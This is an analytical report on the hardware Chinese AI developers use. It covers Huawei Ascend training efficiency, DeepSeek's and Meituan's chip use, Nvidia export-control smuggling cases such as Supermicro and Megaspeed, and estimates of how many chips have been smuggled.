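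The team split the attention calculations across two dies instead of four and moved data that the chips seldom needed into the servers' ordinary memory. It also rewrote the slowest programs, partly with an AI agent built for the purpose, and merged many of the small ones. Utilisation almost tripled, to 34.22%. A developer without this expertise would have needed almost three times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

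An earlier report in the newsletter chinaaidispatch says the cluster has roughly 1,000 cards. It puts utilisation at 34.9%, compared with 50% to 55% on Nvidia hardware, and infers that training on Ascend costs about 50% more. That calculation leaves out the chips' prices and the 910C's theoretical speed, which is much lower than that of Nvidia's newest chips.

This kind of post-training uses the same sequence of calculations as pre-training, so the result is good evidence that Ascend chips can handle a very large and complicated model. But the scale was far smaller, and at the utilisation the team achieved, 1,000 910Cs would need about 14 months to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training.

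### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek's experience with Ascend is harder to reconstruct because most of the information comes from leaks and unnamed sources. In 2025 the company tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Huawei sent a team of engineers to help on site, but that DeepSeek still struggled to complete a successful run. Inference on the chips was more successful. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the difficulties "growing pains" and expected Huawei to overcome them.

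DeepSeek continued to adapt its models to Huawei's chips. The experimental V3.2-Exp model supported Ascend and Huawei's CANN software on its release day, according to Tom's Hardware. Before V4 came out, DeepSeek worked with Huawei and Cambricon to rewrite parts of the model's code, according to a Particle News summary of a report by The Information. DeepSeek released the V4 preview on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend.

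Reports disagree about whether DeepSeek also trained V4 on Ascend. Shen writes that V4-Pro relied on domestic chips only for inference, and 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia hardware. Reuters reported that some of the training ran on Ascend chips but did not specify the stage. Machine Heart's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* describes both V4 and LongCat as trained entirely on Chinese-made accelerators. The first three accounts are compatible if DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some of the post-training. Machine Heart's claim conflicts with that explanation and with signs in V4's published weights that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

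The most specific information about DeepSeek's hardware comes from a private investor session whose transcript leaked online. In July 2026, while the company was raising money from outside institutions for the first time, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had received an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he likened to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. He mentioned the Ascend 950 series in particular.

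Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports, from minutes of Liang's remarks, that DeepSeek's computing power was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. If that total includes the Huawei chips and Liang's comparison of them to 4,000 B200s is right, they make up nearly half of it, since 4,000 B200s have the 8-bit speed of about 9,200 H100s.

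DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, so given the delivery dates, most of the hardware that Liang described in July probably arrived too late for V4's pre-training. The company could have pre-trained the model with much less hardware. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved for V3, 10,000 H800s could have completed V4-Pro's pre-training in about 34 days.

Sixteen thousand Ascends would suit DeepSeek's inference needs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a fleet that size could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. They put demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. Any spare capacity could go to reinforcement learning. According to index.vn, DeepSeek said that V4-Pro could become much cheaper after large deliveries of the Ascend 950.

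### How many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip

Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compare Ascends with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and find a different ratio for each kind of work. The last column of the table applies these ratios to DeepSeek's 16,000 chips.

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per GB300 | GB300s equal to 16,000 Ascends |
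|---|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 | 8,000 |
| Raw arithmetic and delivered inference | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Delivered training of frontier models | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

Huawei comes closest to Nvidia in memory, where the 950DT has about half the GB300's bandwidth and capacity. Its arithmetic is about a fifth as fast in comparable number formats. The older 910C is about a third as fast as the GB300 at 16 bits, but it lacks 8-bit floating point.

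In Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's model, it takes 2.9 to 3.3 950DTs to match one GB300 at inference. This ratio lies between those for memory and arithmetic because generating text depends on both. The model also suggests that a 950DT and a GB300 use about the same energy per generated token, while a 910C uses three times as much.

The ratio for training starts from the five-to-one gap in arithmetic speed and also reflects the time that chips in a large cluster lose to communication, waiting and breakdowns. It reaches eight to ten if the Nvidia cluster uses 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of its theoretical speed for training as the Huawei cluster does. This is the least certain part of the comparison, because it depends on software that is still improving. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled its utilisation without changing the chips. Better software could bring the ratio for the 950DT down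 towards five, but it would fall below five only if Huawei's clusters used their chips more efficiently than Nvidia's do.

Two training runs provide a rough check on the model. DeepSeek got about 330 trillion operations per second from each H800 when training V3, while Meituan's figures imply 67 trillion for each of its chips. Meituan therefore needed about five domestic accelerators to do the work of one H800. A Blackwell chip with 2.3 times the H800's speed and the same utilisation would match about eleven of Meituan's accelerators. That is slightly above the modelled range, which is unsurprising if Meituan used 910Bs.

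A high ratio makes training on Ascend slower and more expensive, but doesn't rule it out. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and lost time. They estimate that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in five days. They think a full development programme, including experiments, would require 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class for much of a year.

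DeepSeek may soon have many more Ascends, as it reportedly plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia that would hold at least 160,000 950DTs, ten times the allocation Liang described. At eight to ten Ascends per GB300, they would have the training power of 16,000 to 20,000 GB300s. If they could all work together on one network, they could pre-train a K3-sized model in about 15 days by the same estimate. However, DeepSeek reportedly intends to use them to run models rather than train them. If it keeps to that plan and continues to train on Nvidia chips, a shortage of Ascends will not be the reason. DeepSeek may think its engineers' time is worth more than the cost of getting Nvidia hardware.

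### What job advertisements and model pages reveal

Companies also reveal their hardware indirectly, for instance in job postings. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. In one posting, ByteDance sought someone to run its main inference software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. In another, it gave priority to applicants who knew how to optimise training or inference on Ascend and Cambricon chips.

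Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. They regard small models and the post-training of large ones as exceptions. Zhipu mentioned in a posting that GLM-Image was trained on domestic chips, which is some evidence that companies like to advertise such achievements. Wu and colleagues also found a DeepSeek posting for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, which supports the reported location of the new data centre but not the number or type of chips.

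Job postings describe the skills a company wants, which can differ from what its existing staff do, and they don't show how many chips it has. "Rarely" still fits the public evidence, but the study's six companies did not include Meituan, which has the strongest claim to be an exception. The study also came out six days before LongCat 2.0.

*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) covered the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of early May 2026. A program searched each model's description page, research paper and code for signs of particular chips. For example, "CUDA" counted as a strong sign of Nvidia chips and "HCCL" as a strong sign of Huawei chips. When the signs were weaker, a language model judged them.

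Of 3,876 models, over 40% had no indication of which chips they were trained on. Nvidia appeared in 1,581, more than two thirds of those with any indication. Among well-known labs, only Zhipu disclosed training on Ascend in its documentation.

The method could miss domestic chips and overcount Nvidia. LongCat's model card contains only the phrase "AI ASIC superpods", which matches none of the listed search terms, so the card alone would count as giving no sign of the hardware used. A mention of CUDA may come from instructions for running a model rather than from how it was trained. Download counts also favour small and older models. The survey is good evidence that developers often don't disclose their hardware, but the shares it found cannot be used to estimate shares of training compute.

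### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

Meituan has reasons to emphasise Chinese hardware. 数智前线 describes it as one of Ascend's largest internet customers and one of the first companies to support Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, has publicly backed Huawei's work on its own chips. The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* calls LongCat a model "designed to prove the domestic stack works at scale". Meituan also wants a supply of computing power that a foreign government can't cut off. These motives could have led it to exaggerate, but they also explain why it would spend years on a difficult project that a company racing to build the best model might avoid.

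Huawei, which reported the Pangu Ultra result itself, has an even more direct interest, since high utilisation figures help it sell chips. The Shenzhen post-training result is less independent than it appears, because chinaaidispatch lists a Huawei division among the participants. Still, the Shenzhen team published its poor initial utilisation and detailed measurements of what slowed the chips, which makes its account more credible than a press release.

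Chinese authorities reportedly urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei hardware, according to a 2025 Tom's Hardware report that Ríos and colleagues cite. This political pressure also gives a company reason to mention Huawei's Ascend chips prominently and be vague about which chips it used for training. DeepSeek could accurately describe a model as "optimised for Ascend" even if it trained the model on Nvidia chips and adapted it later.

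Companies may also want to hide what they used. A developer that disclosed using smuggled Nvidia chips would be admitting to a breach of US rules, and one that disclosed renting chips abroad might draw attention to its supplier. Naming Huawei is risky too. In May 2025 US officials warned that using its Ascend 910-series chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. This may be why Meituan refers only to "AI ASICs".

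Liang's remarks are unusual because he did not intend them for the public. He was trying to raise money, so he may have wanted to make DeepSeek's resources look impressive. The prospect of state money may also have influenced what he said about Huawei, since chinaaidispatch had reported that China's national chip fund would lead the round. But a founder who wanted to exaggerate would have had little reason to admit, as Liang did, that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all the new money on computing.

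DeepSeek openly reported training V3 on H800s, which had been legal to buy, but Ríos and colleagues found no disclosure in its documentation that it had trained V4 on Ascend. Pre-training V4 on Chinese chips would have been a triumph for both DeepSeek and Huawei, and DeepSeek could have announced it without naming the supplier, as Meituan did with its own model. DeepSeek's silence therefore makes it more likely that V4's pre-training ran on Nvidia hardware.

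## Criminal cases and press investigations of smuggling

If DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia hardware, it could have bought the chips while that was legal, rented them abroad or used smuggled ones. Evidence of smuggling comes from criminal cases, customs seizures and journalists' investigations. This evidence leaves little doubt that restricted chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars have reached China, but it seldom shows who used them.

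The evidence also varies in strength. A guilty plea establishes the defendant's own crime, but an indictment contains only accusations, and press reports often rely on unnamed sources. The table lists the main cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Scale | Status | AI developer named as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers from the US company Supermicro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million sent to China | one guilty plea, one trial due in 2027, one fugitive | none |
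| Network of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman | at least $160 million | one guilty plea, two people charged | none |
| Servers seized in Malaysia | about $25 million | customs investigation | none |
| Black-market sales in China in 2025 | at least $1 billion | press investigation | none |
| Chips missing from an audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | about 50,000 chips | criminal investigation, no charges; Nvidia says it has found them | none |
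| Shipments linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive | about 240,000 chips | press reports | DeepSeek |
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | 56 chips | purchasing records | none |
| Servers dismantled abroad and sent to China | unclear | press report, doubted by Nvidia | DeepSeek |
| Nvidia servers rented inside China | unclear | financing filings, disputed by the developer | Moonshot AI |

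By mid-November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026). The statement refers to "billions of dollars' worth" of hardware, most of it probably from the Supermicro case.

### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

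The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how the scheme allegedly worked. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. False documents listed Company-1 as the final user so that Supermicro's own staff would approve the orders.

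Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Fortune (2026) describes the whole amount as the value of the smuggling conspiracy, but prosecutors explicitly say only that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China, between late April and mid-May 2025.

The servers that went to China were probably worth well over $510 million. Prosecutors say the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Supermicro's compliance team during an audit in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. Malaysian customs officers valued 30 AI servers they seized in October 2026 at about $400,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,300 servers, too few to explain thousands of replicas, while the full $2.5 billion would buy more than 6,000.

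The defendants also prepared some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in the warehouse using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummy servers and their boxes.

The Justice Department's announcement doesn't name the chips, but eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the $510 million batch included B200s and H200s. At the usual eight chips per server, the batch would have contained around 10,000 chips. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10,000 H200s could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about twelve weeks, and 10,000 B200s could do so in a little over five. Three weeks of shipments by one network could therefore have supplied one of the largest known Chinese training runs if a single developer received all the servers, but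 nothing in the public record shows that this happened.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, as a court filing showed on 9 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Three were the conspiracies in the indictment, and the fourth was obstruction of justice (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 when his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which might matter to the defence. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and they had not then accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that there was a smuggling conspiracy, but it doesn't prove every sum in the indictment or that Liaw took part.

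The press has identified a Bangkok firm called OBON as the recipient of the servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An attentive seller could have done the same calculation. According to Grunewald, in most of the alleged cases a little-known company orders and receives far more AI chips than it has any clear use for.

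### Smaller prosecutions and customs seizures

The other US cases involve much smaller sums. In December 2025 the Department of Justice said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. One man, Hsu, had pleaded guilty and was on bond awaiting sentencing. Two others, Yuan and Gong, were in custody on conspiracy charges.

Prosecutors allege that after US authorities detained a shipment of GPUs, Yuan led discussions about a story that would get it released. He also allegedly took part in conversations about giving the authorities false information about the ultimate customer. Investigators can therefore prove that a shipment was illegal and still struggle to identify the customer.

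Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. Grunewald notes that the chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

Malaysia began controlling the movement of American AI chips in 2025, and its customs service has since made two large seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. In June 2026 officers found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The sender had declared them as "computer components" and planned to re-export them to another place in Asia, which requires a permit (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). On 15 October officers found 30 servers worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million) in the airport's free trade zone. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs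 authority says* (2026) reports that the authorities were closing in on a suspected smuggling syndicate.

Customs officials said the October shipment came from one Asian country and was going to another, but named neither, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The obvious guess is that the destination was China. The seizures confirm that people move restricted servers through Malaysia under false descriptions, but they provide little evidence about China's supply, because these servers never arrived. The combined value of the seized servers is about 1% of what Company-1 bought from Supermicro.

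### The black market in 2025

Court cases mostly describe how chips leave their declared route. Wu and Olcott (2025) give the best-known account of resale inside China in the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. They analysed dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. They found that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened its controls in April 2025. The B200 was the most sought-after chip on the black market and was widely available.

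The April controls had blocked sales of the H20, and this may have led some customers to the black market. But buyers who wanted to train large models already had good reason to prefer the B200, which is about 15 times as fast as the H20 at 8-bit precision.

BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025) reports Nvidia's statement to Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient. That may well be true, but it is consistent with the contracts, since a developer with no legal way to buy a B200 might accept a high price and do without the manufacturer's support.

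The Financial Times and the Supermicro prosecutors relied on different kinds of evidence, and both found large numbers of B200s going to China in the spring of 2025. Their totals can't be added together because the $510 million batch left within the newspaper's three-month window. The prosecutors could have counted some servers leaving Southeast Asia that the newspaper also counted when they were on sale in China.

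### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia servers and rents out their computing power. By November 2025, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. Many of them served Alibaba and other Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally lawful. The smuggling investigation concerns chips that may have been sent on to China.

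Megaspeed had an unusual background for such a large Nvidia customer. In a letter asking the commerce secretary to act, US senator Cotton (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed had no reported revenue when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer in 2023, and its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that the review "did not find any red flags" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026)). New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees there and heard that most of the directors worked in China.

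In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 were worth around $1.7 billion at Megaspeed's average price, and outnumbered the roughly 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under the new US licences. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

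Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". If so, the 50,000 chips are not evidence of smuggling. But Nvidia hasn't published how many it found in the warehouses or how it checked that they were real. The Supermicro defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on replicas, so counting labelled boxes would not prove that the real chips were there. Nvidia's count would be better evidence if it had switched the servers on. It is also odd for a rental company to store so many expensive chips instead of renting them out.

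Nvidia may be unable to tell from its own data whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Teter told the committees that Nvidia's chips have no built-in tracking mechanism, and compared them to laptops and Toyota trucks, which their makers cannot locate after a sale. When asked whether Megaspeed had diverted chips, he answered, "I don't think I know that even today". Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling.

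### The investigations and Nvidia's contact with officials

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive and no relation to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

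Teter testified that he ordered the no-sell listing because Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the listing. Teter also said nobody had raised a concern about diversion, though the Commerce Department's request for records should at least have prompted someone to ask about it.

Nvidia's contact with investigators became controversial in November 2026, when the New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel had emailed BIS officials about the Megaspeed case in August 2025. The general counsel wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The officials declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year the Commerce Department paused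 its inquiry. This account comes from Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline that relies largely on unnamed officials.

The headline of *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that the two events are connected, but their order is weak evidence that Nvidia stopped the inquiry. The same timeline would also fit a pause requested by the Justice Department, because regulators often step back when prosecutors begin a criminal case.

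Singapore has run its own investigation since February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases, which the government stresses has nothing to do with espionage (Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Its police found no offence by Alice Huang but warned her and barred her from returning, while investigations continued (The Straits Times (2026), in *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*).

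Megaspeed has pledged to cooperate with the US authorities (Scripps News, *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation*, 2026) and has begun an internal investigation (ABC News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe*, 2026). By 1 December 2026, neither US department had announced charges in the case.

### Alice Huang and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to gather information. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation. Nobody has publicly proved the spying allegation, and China denies it. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that its secrets or US national security were harmed, according to *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026), an article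 by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com.

The affair is poor evidence of where the chips went, although it attracted far more attention than they did. Alice Huang's business dealings matter more. Two people who know her told The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is nearly five times the number of chips missing from Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed. Grunewald warns that it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

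If the account is right, her network moved three times as much hardware by value as Company-1 bought from Supermicro. The figures are plausible because they work out to about $31,000 per chip, close to the average of $34,000 that Megaspeed paid. But the word of two unnamed acquaintances is not enough to support so large a claim, and shipping documents or payment records would be much stronger evidence.

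In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China. By then, according to the Supermicro indictment, most or all of the $510 million batch was already on its way. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

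Huang also told the senators that he had not immediately known that Megaspeed was on the no-sell list. A day earlier, Teter had told the House committees that he informed Huang "right away". The contradiction affects the credibility of Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed, including its assurance that it has found the missing chips.

### What Chinese purchasing records contain

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese government records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the sellers were companies without Nvidia's credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

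These records show the last step of the route, which most criminal cases leave out. But the quantities are far too small for a large training run. Even if all 56 chips were H100s on one network, they would need about 42 years to pre-train Kimi K3. The chips could still be useful for academic research, small models or military applications.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment, at about $268,000, was worth less than one of the servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026.

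C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Such a search would miss servers declared as "computer components", like those in the shipment that Malaysia seized in June. Private AI companies have no general duty to publish their purchases, so these records are a poor guide to what developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot buy.

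### Claims about named developers

Prosecutors have little need to identify the final user, because a court can convict someone of knowingly exporting the chips without the required licence without finding out who used them or what they were used to train. US investigators may know more than they have disclosed. The messages they describe in the Supermicro case covered the quantities of servers and where in China the defendants planned to send them.

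Claims that name a developer come mainly from the press. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips. It said the servers were first installed in data centres outside China, where they could pass inspection, then dismantled and shipped to China in parts.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such an operation and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". Three months later, US prosecutors described the replicas in Company-1's warehouse, which required at least as much effort as the alleged operation. The indictment doesn't confirm the story about DeepSeek, but it weakens the objection that nobody would make such an effort. DeepSeek released its V4 preview in April 2026, so the report's timing fits that model. However, DeepSeek could instead have used Blackwell chips in a rented data centre abroad.

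In November 2026 the press also connected Alice Huang's companies with DeepSeek, but no public court record supports this yet. If her network brought 240,000 chips into China, DeepSeek could have received only a small part of them, since its founder put its total computing power in July 2026 at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips.

In a May 2026 article that Grunewald cites, Bloomberg reported that the US government suspected smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to Alibaba through Thailand. Alibaba also rented chips in Southeast Asia, so investigators would have to show that particular servers entered China.

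Chinese financing filings reported by Bloomberg in November 2026 indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers, and its supplier was part of an online liquor business. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, somebody probably smuggled the servers, though Moonshot may only have rented them.

The filings concern different servers from the GB300 servers in Thailand that the White House accused Moonshot of using, and both claims could be true. Neither shows where Moonshot pre-trained K3. An investigator would need to know when Moonshot had access to each group of servers, how many servers were in each group and what Moonshot ran on them.

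## Statistical estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Criminal cases and press investigations cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. To estimate the total, analysts have to make an assumption about how much went unnoticed. The simplest way is to divide the number of chips known to have been smuggled by the share they think is detected. If investigators have found 100 smuggled chips and usually find one in four, smugglers moved about 400.

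Analysts could estimate the share of smuggled chips that has been detected if they had two independent lists of smuggled chips and could match them. Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark 100 fish, release them and make a second catch. If 10 of the 50 fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. For chips, however, Epoch AI could not tell how many of those that the Financial Times found on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme. Without knowing that overlap, analysts have to assume a detection rate, and their estimate of the total depends heavily on it.

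The main public estimates come from Epoch AI, the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security) and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. All three use Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst gives each uncertain input a range and a program picks a random value from every range, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs, so it can be too narrow if the ranges are wrong.

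### Epoch AI's count of diverted chips

Epoch AI's model, published in April 2026, estimates both the number of chips diverted from their declared route and the number resold in China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI lists twelve allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total.

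Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived in the Supermicro case, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips in the Megaspeed case. It also assumes that reporting in general is about 80% accurate. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, which has a median of about 25% and a 90% range given as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note.

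A simplified version uses the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others come to 191,000 H100e, and 80% of that is 153,000. The table shows 153,000 divided by different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Undetected H100e for each one detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 9 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 3 |
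| 60% | 255,000 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 0.25 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simplified calculation, from 10% to 80%, gives totals close to the two ends of this interval, so uncertainty about that rate is enough to produce almost the whole range.

Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies errors in the case list. At a detection rate of 25%, each H100e on the list adds 3.2 to the total. If Nvidia is right that it has found the missing Megaspeed chips, the simplified total falls from 612,000 to about 430,000. If all 50,000 chips went to China, the total rises to 790,000.

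Using one detection rate for every case is also questionable, because large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. A 25% rate implies that for every network the size of Supermicro's, three more went undetected. If investigators caught 80% of the chips moved by networks as large as Supermicro's and Megaspeed's but only 25% of the rest, the simplified total would be about 257,000.

The later allegation that Alice Huang's network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China instead suggests a low detection rate. If it is true and most of these chips did not pass through Megaspeed, Epoch AI's list missed a network larger than any it included. But it would be wrong to add the 240,000 chips to the list and divide by 25% again, because the original division already allowed for undetected chips.

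### Why a detection rate of a quarter

Epoch AI chose its detection rate partly by analogy with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers more similar to chip smuggling than the drug trade is. Drug investigators mostly have to intercept the goods, whereas prosecutors who catch a repeat chip smuggler can use the company's records to find servers shipped years earlier.

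Other evidence suggests that smuggling is difficult to detect. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* identifies eleven tactics that smugglers could use between buying the chips and delivering them, and concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes how smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

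Searches of public records also find very little smuggling. The 50 shipments that C4ADS (2026) identified from trade data were worth less than 3% as much as the servers that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants sent to China. But this detection rate applies only to searches of trade data, and journalists and prosecutors have other ways to detect smuggling.

None of this evidence shows how many chips have been smuggled. Tax authorities can audit randomly chosen taxpayers to learn how much evasion they normally miss. A similar test for chips would check where a random sample of exported servers ended up. Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China. With that data, analysts could measure the smuggling rate instead of guessing it.

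### Counting sellers inside China

The resale half of Epoch AI's model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were active online, and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and a wider range, 20 to 200, for 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumes a seller usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

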